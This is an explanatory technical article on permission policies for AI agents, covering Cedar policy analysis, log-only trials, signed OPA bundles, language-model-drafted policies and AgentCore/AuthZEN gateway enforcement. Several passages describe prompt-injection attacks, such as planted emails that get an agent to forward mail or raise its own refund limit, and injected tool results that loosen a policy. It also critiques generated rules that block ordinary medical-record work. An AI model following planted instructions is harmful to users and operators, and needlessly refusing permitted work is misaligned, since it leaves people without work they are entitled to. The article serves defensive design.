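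The added condition narrows the exception, so the permit applies to more orders. Tests could easily miss this. An author who tried limited-edition orders of 30 and 250 units would see both refused before and after the edit.

A policy change can also remove access by mistake. In AWS's release post, a photo-sharing application has one policy that lets owners see all their photos and lets everyone see public image files. A developer splits it into three policies for readability, and one of them forbids access to private photos. The comparison result is "Less permissive" because the new forbid also stops owners from opening their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition into an `unless` clause on the public permit makes the new version equivalent to the original.

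The tool can also examine a single set of policies. It looks for these problems, among others:

- **A permit that can never apply.** AWS's example requires a customer's tier to be Gold and Platinum at once. The author meant "or".
- **A permit that always applies.** Another example grants a discount if the quantity is at least 100, or less than 100, or the customer is Platinum.
- **A permit cancelled by a forbid.** One policy permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers, so the permit has no effect.
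- **A permit that another permit makes redundant.** Deleting it would change nothing, and its author may have believed otherwise.

AgentCore can run this kind of check whenever someone adds or changes a policy, and it takes into account the policies already in the engine. With the setting `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS` it rejects a policy that is too permissive, too restrictive or has no effect, while with `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` it checks only the schema. The strict setting seems right for ordinary work, but it would probably also reject a rule that forbids all refunds, which the shop might want quickly if the agent went wrong. The shop should try that emergency rule in advance.

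### What a proof covers

The argument that the translation is correct existed only on paper in 2024 but now has a machine-checked proof. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes the proof and a method for turning the solver's output into a concrete request that a person can read. The proof work took about 500 hours. With that foundation, Torlak needed a single working day to model and verify five analyses used at AWS. On eight example applications published by Cedar's developers, the median query took under 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool reported findings in three of the applications.

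One of the five analyses checks whether two policy sets ever allow the same request. To guard the $500 limit, the shop could write a second set, never put into service, whose only policy permits refunds of $500 or more. It would then require that the two sets never allow the same request. If a colleague later added a permit for refunds up to $1,000 for loyal customers, the check would fail and return an example of a refund that breaks the limit. With this check in place, Request B's refusal would no longer depend on everyone remembering not to write a broader permit.

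The proof covers only requests and data that match the schema, so it can miss the difference the refund edit makes. Suppose the schema requires every order to have an age. For any order that has one, "more than 90" and "not at most 90" mean the same, so Cedar Analysis would correctly report the old and new rules as equivalent, and a reviewer who relied on that result might drop the edit as pointless. But the shop wants the edit for cases where the database omits the age despite the schema. The test with no age catches the difference because a test can include data that the schema rules out.

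The proof also assumes that the solver is correct and that the data contains every entity the policies mention. AWS runs a Rust version of the analyses in production and compares it daily with the verified version on random inputs, so the evidence for the production code comes from testing.

Tests and proofs can't establish that the rule is the one the shop wanted. If the author counts the 90 days from purchase and finance meant delivery, the tests will contain the same misreading and pass, and the solver won't report an error. Millstone and colleagues likewise write that Cedar Analysis can find conflicts and ineffective rules, but a person remains responsible for choosing the right limit. This is another reason for someone from finance to read the test table, which requires no knowledge of Cedar or Rego.

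### Log-only mode

After the checks, the shop can try the new rule on live traffic without letting it refuse anyone. AgentCore calls this log-only mode, and AWS's documentation describes two versions. The shop can set the whole policy engine to log-only, so that it evaluates and logs everything without enforcing any rules, or set only the new rule to log-only while the engine still enforces the others.

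For the refund edit, the shop should add the new forbid rule in log-only mode and keep the old one active. The old rule still denies request C, and the log shows which other refunds the new rule would have stopped. When the results look right, the shop activates the new rule and deletes the old one. Switching the whole engine to log-only would also suspend the $500 limit, which is dangerous for a gateway already in service, though it makes sense for one that has never enforced anything.

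Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, tested a log-only engine on the preview release in December 2025. With a $1,000 limit in place, a test refund of $2,000 went through. AgentCore recorded a "DENY" in its traces, which follow each request through the system, but the ordinary application logs showed success for both the $2,000 refund and one of $500. Anyone relying on those logs would have concluded that the policy would have allowed both. Before the shop relies on an absence of refusals, it should therefore send a request that it knows the rule refuses and check that it can find the refusal.

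A log-only trial uses current data, including today's missing dates, which an old log might not contain. But the agent never receives a refusal from the rule on trial, so the shop won't learn how the agent responds to one until enforcement begins.

### Signed bundles and revisions

An organization may run many copies of the decision point, and a merged edit has no effect until it reaches them. Open Policy Agent (OPA) distributes rules and data in compressed archives called bundles. A bundle can include a revision identifier. The example in OPA's *Bundles* uses a commit hash, which ties the running rules to the version that people reviewed.

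1. A build system packs the merged files, adds the revision and signs the bundle. The signature covers a list of the files with a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if the file's contents change.
2. The build system uploads the bundle to a web server.
3. Each copy of OPA asks the server for updates at intervals, every 10 to 20 seconds in the documentation's example.
4. OPA checks the signature with a public key that the shop installed separately, then checks the list of files and recalculates the hashes.
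5. If everything matches, OPA switches to the new rules without a restart. Otherwise it keeps the old bundle and reports the failure.

Signing helps only if the shop configures OPA to require it, because OPA accepts unsigned bundles by default. OPA can also receive a "delta bundle", which changes individual pieces of data without resending the rest, but delta bundles can't be signed. The $500 limit in the Rego version of the refund policy is data, so if the shop updated it by delta bundle, the new limit would be unsigned even if the rules were signed.

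Open Policy Agent (OPA) describes the updates as "eventually consistent", meaning all copies should end up with the same rules, but not at the same moment. For some seconds after the release, one copy refuses the refund on an undated order while another still allows it. An agent that retries after a refusal may reach the copy with the old rule and get its refund. A copy that loses its connection to the server is delayed much longer, because it keeps using the last bundle it activated. If the shop has configured OPA to save bundles to disk, that copy may load the old rules again after a restart.

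For the refund edit, a few seconds of disagreement between copies are probably tolerable. If the shop were closing a hole that someone was exploiting, it could stop refunds at the enforcement point until every copy reported the new revision. The shop should also ship rules and the data they depend on in one bundle. OPA doesn't guarantee the order in which separate bundles load, so a new rule could load before the limit it reads.

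Rolling back works the same way. The shop reverts the edit in the repository or puts the previous bundle back on the server, and each copy picks it up at its next request. A rollback does not recover the money from bad refunds, and in this case it also reopens the original hole, so the shop might prefer to keep the new rule and handle undated orders by hand. OPA ignores a bundle's signing time, which makes rollback easy but also lets an attacker who controls the server restore an old, properly signed bundle with weaker rules.

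### Who may change the policy

These safeguards are of little use if the agent can edit the rules. A customer could then email the agent, telling it to raise the refund limit to $5,000 and asking for a refund within the new limit. If the agent complied, the decision point would correctly apply the new limit and approve the refund. Millstone and colleagues therefore require that the agent can neither change its policy nor choose which policy applies to it. Their platform attaches the agent's identity to each call, separately from the arguments the agent writes, because an agent that could impersonate another might get a looser policy.

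They also divide authority among people. The owner of the data sets the maximum permissions for any agent, and each agent's policy can only narrow them. At the shop, finance would own the $500 limit. The agent's developer could lower it to $200 for a trial period, but a developer's rule allowing $1,000 would have no effect. A shop using plain Cedar could approximate this by letting developers add only forbid policies, which cannot grant new permissions. Or it could run Cedar Analysis on every proposed change and require approval from finance whenever the result is "More permissive" or "Incomparable".

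Someone can change what an agent is allowed to do without access to the rule files. A person who can switch a gateway's policy engine to log-only mode can turn off every limit, and a person who can replace OPA's public key can make it accept their own bundles. The decision point needs very little access. By default, OPA's API rejects changes to rules that came from a bundle, and the OPA project advises giving the software only download rights to the storage that holds the bundles. The project's sample configuration also grants upload rights, but the project recommends those only for testing.

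Millstone and colleagues do not consider threats from malicious policy authors. An employee who can both write and approve a rule could permit refunds to a friend, and a signed bundle would distribute that rule to every decision point. Requiring a second person's approval makes this harder. With this requirement, the shop can also accept policy text drafted by a language model, provided the model can't approve the draft, sign the bundle or change the engine's mode.

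## Policies drafted by language models, 2025–2026

The shop's two refund rules are quick to write because its agent has one job and the finance department already knows the limits. Rules for a personal assistant that reads mail, edits files and books travel are harder to write. When such an agent forwards an email, it may be doing what its owner asked, or it may be leaking data by following instructions in another email. A rule that forbids forwarding would prevent the leak but also block the legitimate task. Separate policies for every task would be hard to maintain, because users keep inventing tasks and every new tool adds more cases.

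*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents and found that only seven had rules precise enough to check. Five of those seven had rules for the agent as a whole, and all five concerned agents with a narrow job, such as airline support. Of the other benchmarks, 49 gave the agent no rules, and 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing "unsafe" requests without defining the word.

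Since 2025, several research groups and AWS have used language models to draft missing permission rules for AI agents. An ordinary program still checks each tool call against the finished policy, so a planted instruction can't override a refusal. But the program enforces a badly drafted rule just as strictly as a good one.

### A new policy for each task

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) proposed Conseca, which writes a policy for each task a user gives the agent. A language model drafts the policy from the user's request, the tools' documentation, some example policies, and any facts the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, these facts included the date, the user's name, the email addresses in the mailbox, and the names of files and folders. The agent reads the text of emails, but the policy model never does, so instructions planted there can't change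 the policy.

For each operation, the policy states whether the agent may use it, what pattern its arguments must match, and why. In one example, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work email and answer anything urgent. The policy lets the agent send mail from Alice to addresses at work.com if the subject contains "urgent", and forbids deleting anything. When the program refuses a command, it returns the reason so the agent can try something else.

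In this example, the stated reason limits recipients to people on Alice's list of work contacts, but the rule's pattern accepts any address at work.com. Someone who approved the policy after reading only the reason would have allowed more recipients than they intended. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, or possibly other software, to check that the reason and the rule agree.

They tried Conseca on 20 office tasks with an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and averaged the results over five trials:

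| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |

The agent failed some tasks under Conseca because Conseca refused harmless commands that the task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file for a summary, and the simple agent then got stuck. But Conseca also blocked an attack that the permissive fixed policy let through. The researchers planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user told the agent to do whatever urgent emails requested. The experiment used a single attack and 20 invented tasks, so its results can't show how often Conseca would fail in practice.

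The exception points to a limit of the design. If a user asks the agent to carry out the requests in a manager's email, Conseca has to write the rules without reading that email, so it must either guess what the manager wants or block most of the requests.

### Policies that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account. A language model then proposes adding permission to read recent mail, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. After the agent finds the name, the next policy allows posts only to that account.

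By this point the policy model has read text that an attacker could have written. A planted instruction might persuade it to let the agent send the whole inbox to a stranger. Progent therefore uses a solver to compare each proposed policy with the current one, much as Cedar Analysis compares two versions of a policy. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

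A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If a new policy allows any call that the old one blocked, Progent treats the change as an expansion and requires approval. The user can configure Progent to ask a person, refuse every expansion, or accept every expansion. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents that handle banking, messages, travel and office work. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% without a defense to 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent.

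In both of these tests, Progent accepted every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked none of them, and the gains came from the policies that GPT-4o wrote. The first policy alone, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had a manageable workload, but a reviewer in an experiment is probably more attentive than a tired employee.

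*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that a malicious tool result could cause Progent to loosen its own policy. Requiring approval for expansions of the policy answers this objection if the approver spots the bad ones, but accepting every expansion automatically does not.

Neither Conseca nor Progent would be safe on its own at the shop, because both assume that the person giving the agent a task is honest, and the shop's agent gets its tasks from customers. If a customer asks for a $620 refund, a model that permits whatever the task needs would write a rule allowing request B.

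Progent can combine generated policies with fixed, hand-written ones, which it checks first. If a call matches no fixed rule, the generated policy applies. If finance wrote only a rule allowing refunds under $500, request B would not match that rule, and a generated rule could allow it. To prevent this, finance would have to explicitly forbid refunds of $500 or more.

### Rules prepared in advance

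*AgentGuardian* (2026) describes a system that learns rules from an agent's recorded behavior. The rules cover the inputs and argument values each tool may receive and the order in which the agent may call its tools. The system can update them as new inputs and sequences appear. At the shop, it might learn that the agent always looks up an order before refunding it, a rule nobody had thought to write. But request A could look abnormal if no customer in the recorded period had asked for more than $300, and staff who had been quietly refunding old orders could make request C look normal.

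*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) has developers, possibly with a model's help, write the rules for each application before anyone uses the agent. The same function can have different rules depending on what the user is trying to do. A person can review these rules without time pressure, but the developers have to anticipate what users will want.

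### From written instructions to Cedar

Many organizations already have rules in handbooks and in their agents' system prompts (standing instructions). *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, by Mondl, Maisel and Brock of the company Sondera (2026), describes a pipeline that turns these documents into Cedar. The pipeline also reads the agent's tool definitions, which are written for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol that agents use to discover and call tools.

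1. A program builds a Cedar schema from the tool definitions.
2. Gemini 3 Pro drafts policies from the documents and the schema.
3. Cedar's own tools look for syntax errors, mismatches with the schema, rules that have no effect and rules that conflict. The drafting model gets up to three more attempts to fix what they find.
4. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the draft with the original text and scores it against a rubric. A second call to the same model checks the first one's verdict. The criticism goes back to the drafting model.

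Mondl and colleagues call the resulting policies "formally verified", but only the third step involves formal verification. Cedar's tools can't detect when a policy sets the wrong limit, so only the model in the fourth step might catch the error. Where the handbook is ambiguous, that model could easily interpret it the same way as the drafting model, since both belong to the same family.

In March 2026, AWS announced a similar feature for AgentCore in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A user describes a rule in plain English. According to AWS, the service then drafts candidate Cedar policies, validates them against the tool schema and uses automated reasoning to check safety conditions. Each candidate comes with the findings of this analysis, and the user picks one. The user can therefore compare the draft with the rule they wanted, whereas Mondl and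 colleagues leave that comparison to a model.

Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* reports a trial in which the reviewer asked for a policy that allowed viewing order information but prohibited changes and new orders. The service produced a permit rule for viewing and a forbid rule for changes and new orders. Under default deny, the permit rule alone would have been enough, but the forbid rule also keeps those actions blocked if a later rule permits them. The reviewer found the feature convenient for first drafts but wasn't sure how much it could handle. AWS has since extended the feature to rules about earlier actions, as described in its *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

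### Replaying agents' work on medical records

Mondl and colleagues tested their pipeline on MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks in which an agent reads and updates medical records. The benchmark has no safety rules of its own, so Hong and colleagues had already created 88 for it. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 of them, and an automated hazard analysis supplied the other 38.

Hong and colleagues then sorted the 88 by hand. They set aside 31 that the agent couldn't carry out or that weren't really requirements, and judged that program code could enforce 34 of the remaining 57. They coded 23 of those 34. The benchmark already enforced one more, and the other ten needed medical knowledge the researchers didn't have, such as the correct dosage units for different drugs. Mondl and colleagues compare their own coverage with "23 of the 88", which makes the hand-coded set look less complete than it was.

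Hong and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-5 in three conditions, all with the full written policy in its instructions. In the raw condition, the agent composed its own web requests. The baseline condition gave it eight dedicated tools, and the guardrail condition added the 23 hand-coded rules to those tools. The agent completed 64% of the tasks in the raw condition, 59% with the baseline tools and 67% with the guardrails. The rules therefore did not visibly reduce task completion. Hong and colleagues suggest that the rules helped because each refusal included an explanation of what was wrong and let the agent try again. They also wrote 50 adversarial tasks in which the user tries to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule.

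Mondl and colleagues ran the same written policy through their pipeline and replayed the recorded runs against the resulting Cedar rules. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further checks from Hong and colleagues' server, because the written policy didn't contain them. The last column below shows the number of blocked runs that contained no write, calculated by subtracting those with a write from the total blocked.

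| Tasks | Condition | Unsafe runs, by the 23 coded rules | All runs blocked by Cedar | Blocked, with a write | Blocked, without a write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Raw | 39.0% | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 | 2 of 211 |
| Original | Baseline | 23.0% | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 | 94 of 216 |
| Original | Guardrail | 0.0% | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 | 82 of 214 |
| Adversarial | Raw | 78.0% | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 | 2 of 16 |
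| Adversarial | Baseline | 62.0% | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 | 8 of 17 |
| Adversarial | Guardrail | 0.0% | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 | 10 of 17 |

Mondl and colleagues read the high block rates as evidence that their rules catch violations that the 23 hand-coded rules miss. They write that Cedar's block rate is "consistently higher" than the unsafe rate, but it is lower in both raw rows. They also don't report how many of the 88 written rules their policies cover. The Cedar files in their appendix contain 39 rules that forbid something, of which 19 cite the written policy as their source and 20 cite the server. The pipeline may cover more than Hong and colleagues did, since one Cedar rule can cover several written ones, but the block rates don't establish this.

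A more serious doubt is that the policies hardly distinguished ordinary users from manipulative ones when the agent tried to write to a record. Cedar blocked all 34 raw runs with an attempted write on the adversarial tasks, but it also blocked all 89 on the original tasks, none of which was designed to provoke a violation. A single rule forbidding every write would have scored 100% in all six rows, but it would have prevented the agent from ordering medication or recording a blood-pressure reading.

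### The rules behind the blocks

The appendix also lists how often each rule fired, with all six rows of the experiment added together. Among the rules that forbid something, these fired most often:

| Rule | Times fired | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a write | 416 | Written policy |
| No write without explicit confirmation | 416 | Written policy |
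| Stop after a tool error | 346 | Written policy |
| Service requests must have priority "stat" | 280 | Server |
| The agent must have retrieved the patient's record before a write | 175 | Server |
| No backdating unless the user authorized it | 174 | Written policy |
| Don't repeat a failed write | 173 | Written policy |
| Observations, such as test results, must have an issue date | 149 | Server |
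| No query for more than 50 records | 139 | Written policy |

The first two rules both check whether the agent had restated the patient's identity and the user had then confirmed. They are also the only rules that name what appears to be the raw condition's write tool. The other write-specific rules name the dedicated tools, so they wouldn't apply in the raw condition. A few rules cover every tool, but they seem to have fired rarely, since in the raw condition Cedar blocked only 2 of the 211 original runs without a write. The missing confirmation is therefore the most likely reason for the 89 blocked runs, though the published counts can't prove it because they don't separate the conditions or link firings to individual runs.

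Some of these blocks may have been correct. The agent's instructions told it to get confirmation, and a language model playing the user was available to give it. If the agent tried to write to a patient's record without asking, Cedar blocked a real violation. These runs were recorded, so the agent couldn't react to a refusal. A live agent might have responded by asking the user, getting confirmation and finishing the task, so some of the 89 blocked runs might still have succeeded.

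But some of these blocks may have been false alarms. The server in the guardrail condition has a tool that asks the user to reply "CONFIRM", yet Cedar blocked 85 of the 86 original runs with a write in that condition. In some of them, the agent may have skipped the confirmation, another rule may have fired, or the replay software may have failed to recognize a confirmation that the user had given. Someone would have to read the conversations to find out. Mondl and colleagues also did not measure how many tasks the agent could finish, which would require running it live.

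Confirmation can't explain why runs without a write were blocked. The paper describes such runs as impossible to block, but its figures imply that Cedar blocked 94 of them on the original baseline tasks. The most likely causes are the error rule and the 50-record limit, because they fired most often among the rules that can apply to reads.

Both rules add restrictions that are not in the English policy they came from. Under the written policy, the agent must stop after a tool error, report it and suggest safe next steps. The Cedar version forbids any tool call while the last one counts as failed, which would probably also block the corrected retries that Hong and colleagues credit for the agent's better results with guardrails. The written policy also tells the agent to retrieve only what it needs, but it doesn't set the limit of 50, which a comment in the file calls a heuristic.

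The rule that fired 280 times came from the server. It refuses any service request, such as an order for a test, whose stated priority isn't "stat" (immediately). Another Cedar rule, based on the written policy, refuses "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. Together, the rules allow a routine test only if the agent leaves the priority blank. Because requests with no priority can still pass, a checker looking for rules that no request can satisfy would find nothing wrong.

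The policy set also begins by permitting every action, and all the other rules remove permissions. This gives up the protection of default deny, so if the pipeline overlooks a prohibition in the written policy, the agent may take the prohibited action.

### Reviewing generated policies

Hand-written rules don't avoid these problems, since people also misread handbooks and forget cases. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* calls manual policy writing error-prone. Asking users to confirm every action isn't much better, because tired users approve too much, as Tsai and Bagdasarian note. Few organizations could write a policy by hand for each request. For many agents, the realistic alternative to a generated policy is a paragraph in the prompt asking the model to be careful. Progent's first-draft policies cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5% without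 human help.

The case for human review is that turning English into code involves deciding what the organization wants. Hong and colleagues discuss an airline's rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program can't reliably judge what counts as asking. It could instead block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but hardly any customer would think to do that. Someone responsible for the airline's customer service should decide whether this substitute is acceptable, because a second model has no more authority to decide than the first.

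Overly strict policies can also weaken security. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may turn the protection off altogether if policies are too narrow. A clinic that couldn't order medication through its agent would probably turn the protection off within a day.

The argument for review seems clearly stronger for policies that stay in force for months, because one mistake affects every later request and an hour of reading is a small effort by comparison. The shop can treat a generated draft like any other proposed change, with the same table of test cases, a replay of past requests and a trial in log-only mode. If a clinic replayed its ordinary work and saw 89 of 89 writes blocked, it would know to check the confirmation rules before switching them on.

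A committee would take too long to review a policy written for a single task. For these policies, the shop could let a model draft freely within fixed limits that finance has approved, and have a person review only the updates that expand permissions. On AgentDojo, that person would review 6% of the updates, although an agent with less predictable work might need more review. Tsai and Bagdasarian likewise expect developers to combine generated policies with rules written by experts, and to ask the user before high-risk actions such as unlocking a door.

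## Decision points at the tool gateway, from December 2025

A policy has no effect until an enforcement point applies it to the agent's calls. In December 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a preview of a service that does this for AgentCore, and AWS made it generally available in March 2026. AgentCore users no longer had to build their own enforcement or decision points. In 2026, the AuthZEN standard set a common format for access requests, and a new revision of MCP made tool names visible to ordinary network equipment.

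### A refund call as a Cedar request

An AgentCore gateway gives agents one address for many tools. It forwards calls to MCP servers and can present ordinary web services and cloud functions as MCP tools. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, customers store up to 1,000 Cedar policies in a policy engine and attach the engine to one or more gateways. The engine serves as the decision point and the gateway as the enforcement point. In enforcing mode, the gateway blocks any call that no policy permits.

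AgentCore generates a Cedar schema from the descriptions of the connected tools, and each tool becomes a Cedar action. If the shop connects its refund service under the name `RefundTool`, the service's `process_refund` tool becomes the action `RefundTool___process_refund`. Some AWS examples use two underscores and others use three, so a policy author should copy the name from the gateway's tool list.

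The tool's description also determines how the policy author must write the limit. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an integer argument becomes a Cedar Long and a JSON "number" becomes a Decimal. The condition `amount < 500` therefore works only if the refund tool declares the amount as an integer. Otherwise the author needs Cedar's decimal comparison.

The shop's first rule, adapted from one of AWS's examples, could read:

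```cedar
permit (
    // any caller with a login token
    principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
    // the refund tool
    action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
    // the real identifier is longer
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
    context.input.amount < 500 &&
    principal.hasTag("username") &&
    principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent"
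};
```

Request A reaches the gateway as a tool call accompanied by a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed statement about the caller from a login service. The statement consists of claims, such as the caller's ID, username and role. The gateway builds the Cedar request from the call and the token:

| Part of the request | Where it comes from | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The token's `sub` (subject) claim | The login service |
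| Tags on the principal | The token's other claims | The login service |
| Action | The name of the tool in the call | The model |
| Resource | The gateway that received the call | The shop |
| Context | The arguments of the call | The model |

The model also chooses the action, but this does no harm, because the gateway runs the same tool that it checked.

The 90-day rule is harder to carry over. The earlier Cedar version treats the order as the resource and reads the order's age from its record. In AgentCore, the resource has to be the gateway, and policies can't define new entity types, so there is no order record to read.

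### Facts the model can't alter

A policy can restrict the arguments that the model writes, but those arguments aren't a reliable source of facts. AWS's published 90-day rule has this weakness because it takes the order date from them. The rule also reads the current time from `context.system.now`, and AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether such a rule is possible. *Schema constraints* lets ordinary policies read only `context.input`, and *Policy Overview* lists date comparisons as unsupported. The shop should check that the rule passes validation before relying on it.

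HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a way to give the policies better facts. The customer writes a small function, called an interceptor, that the gateway runs on each request before evaluating the Cedar policies. The shop's interceptor could look up the order in the database and add the order's age to the request.

Policies can read only the arguments a tool declares, so the refund tool would presumably have to declare an argument for the order's age, and the interceptor would have to overwrite any value the model supplied. If the interceptor filled in the age only when the field was empty, the model could supply a false one.

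Token claims work well for facts about people. In a setup that AWS describes, the login service copies an employee's department into the token, and AgentCore verifies the token's signature when a request arrives. The model can't change the department without invalidating the signature. But the claim can become outdated. If Dana leaves the refunds department at noon, a token issued at 11:55 will still list her there until it expires.

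A policy can also compare an argument with a claim. AWS gives the example of an agent that looks up one customer's data while handling another customer's session. If the token contains the customer's number, the permit for looking up orders could include this condition:

```cedar
when {
    principal.hasTag("customer_id") &&
    context.input.customerId == principal.getTag("customer_id")
}
```

The model can write any customer number it likes, but the gateway will forward only calls about the customer in the current session.

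### Tools missing from the list

Before an agent calls a tool, it usually requests a list of tools from the gateway. AgentCore omits from this list any tool the caller could never use. It identifies these tools by partial evaluation, in which the engine fills in the known values and leaves the others open.

When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway has the agent's token but no arguments yet. If the token's username is `refund-agent`, the refund policy's condition reduces to `amount < 500`. Some amounts would satisfy this, so the refund tool appears in the list. If the username is `catalog-agent`, the condition is false for every amount, so the gateway omits the tool.

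The refund agent will therefore see the refund tool even though the gateway would refuse request B. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* notes that the gateway may still refuse a call to a listed tool, because it evaluates each call separately with its arguments.

Hiding a tool from an agent is no substitute for checking the agent's calls. AWS argues that an agent can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists, but a planted instruction can include the tool's name. Filtering the tool list mainly keeps the agent from wasting steps on calls that can't succeed.

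The policies also cover only tools. MCP servers can offer prompts (reusable instructions) and resources (readable data, such as files), and AgentCore's gateway always allows both. If the shop's order server published customer files as MCP resources, an agent with access to the gateway could read them regardless of the policies. The shop would have to offer those files through a tool instead for its policies to apply.

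### Agents acting for people and for other agents

So far, the subject of request A has been the agent, which suits an agent that works through a mailbox on its own. But Dana, the support worker, might instead ask the agent to handle a case for her. If the request names only Dana, the policy applies her permissions, which may allow refunds of any size. If it names only the agent, the agent may open orders for Dana that she isn't allowed to see. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

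The request should therefore identify both Dana and the agent, and the policy should allow the action only if each is entitled to it. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) sets out a draft format for such requests. The user is the subject, taken from the token's `sub` claim. The agent's identity goes into the context. In the draft's examples, it comes from the `client_id` claim, which identifies the software that obtained the token. If one application runs several agents under the same `client_id`, a policy can't distinguish between them.

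AgentCore leaves this choice to whoever issues the tokens. In the policy above, the username belongs to an agent, but in another of AWS's examples, only a user called John may process refunds. When a gateway identifies callers through IAM, AWS's own account system, the principal has an identifier but no tags. The user's name can then appear only in the arguments, which the model writes.

Delegation gets harder when one agent calls another. Suppose Dana gives a case to a triage agent, which passes it to the refund agent. If the triage agent simply forwards its own token, the refund agent will look like the triage agent to the gateway. Cerbos' *MCP authorization standards* recommends RFC 8693, an internet standard for exchanging one token for another, as the best existing way to express the relationship. The new token keeps Dana as the subject and adds an `act` (actor) claim:

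```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "triage-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the one making the call, and the inner one handed it the task. A related claim, `may_act`, names who is allowed to become the actor. Under RFC 8693, access rules may consider only the subject and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed only for information. So if the shop wants the refund agent to have less power when the triage agent calls it, the login service has to put narrower permissions in the new token.

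A gateway that copies only `sub` into its access request discards this chain. Standards for deciding who may get such tokens are also unfinished. IETF's *AuthZEN Token Issuance* (2026), a September draft, covers requests that name a single party and leaves token exchange to companion documents.

### Request A in AuthZEN's format

A gateway and a policy engine from different vendors need a common way to exchange requests and answers. AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, completed one in January 2026. In its Authorization API 1.0, the enforcement point sends a JSON request to the decision point over HTTPS. Request A could look like this:

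```http
POST /access/v1/evaluation
Content-Type: application/json
X-Request-ID: 7f3a-0001

{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "refund-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "refund" },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "5521",
                "properties": { "age_days": 20 } },
  "context":  { "amount": 350 }
}
```

The subject, action and resource are mandatory, and the context is optional. If the agent were working for Dana, she would become the subject and the context would gain an entry for the agent. The answer to request A is `{"decision": true}`. The decision point may add a context of its own, for example to give reasons. Gazitt and colleagues show one reason for administrators and another for users, so the answer to request C could be:

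```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "reason_admin": { "403": "Denied by refund-window" },
    "reason_user": { "403": "A person must review this refund" }
  }
}
```

This partly settles how much to tell the agent, because the enforcement point can log the administrator's reason and pass only the other reason to the agent.

The decision point returns a refusal with HTTP status 200, the code for success, because it has successfully answered the query. A status of 403 means that it rejected the request for a decision. Developers can easily miss this difference, and an enforcement point that checked only for status 200 would release request B.

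An enforcement point can also send several requests in one message and choose whether the decision point should answer all of them, stop at the first refusal or stop at the first permission. If it sends A, B and C, asks to stop at the first refusal, and B is refused, it gets answers for A and B only. It can use other calls to search for the subjects, resources or actions that the policies would allow, and a gateway could use the results to filter its tool list.

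The standard covers the messages but little of their content. It doesn't define names for actions and resource types, or specify where each fact belongs, so the amount in request A could equally be a property of the action. It also leaves the policy language and the decision point's internal design to the vendor.

An answer can include an instruction, such as to notify a supervisor of the refund. If an enforcement point doesn't understand an instruction that comes with a permission, AuthZEN allows it to either proceed or refuse, whereas XACML 1.0 required it to refuse. Unless the shop and its vendors agree to more than AuthZEN requires, a refund could go out without the supervisor hearing about it.

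Gazitt and colleagues also state that the decision point must rely on the enforcement point to send correct values, so it can't determine whether `age_days` came from the order database or from the model.

Differences in naming already make policies hard to move between products:

| Product or draft | Subject | Action | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | Caller from the token | The tool | The gateway |
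| ToolHive | Caller from the token | The MCP operation, such as a tool call | The tool |
| Strands Agents | The user | The tool | A fixed value, "agent" |
| AuthZEN's draft for MCP | The user | The tool, unless the tool specifies otherwise | Whatever the tool specifies, such as an order |

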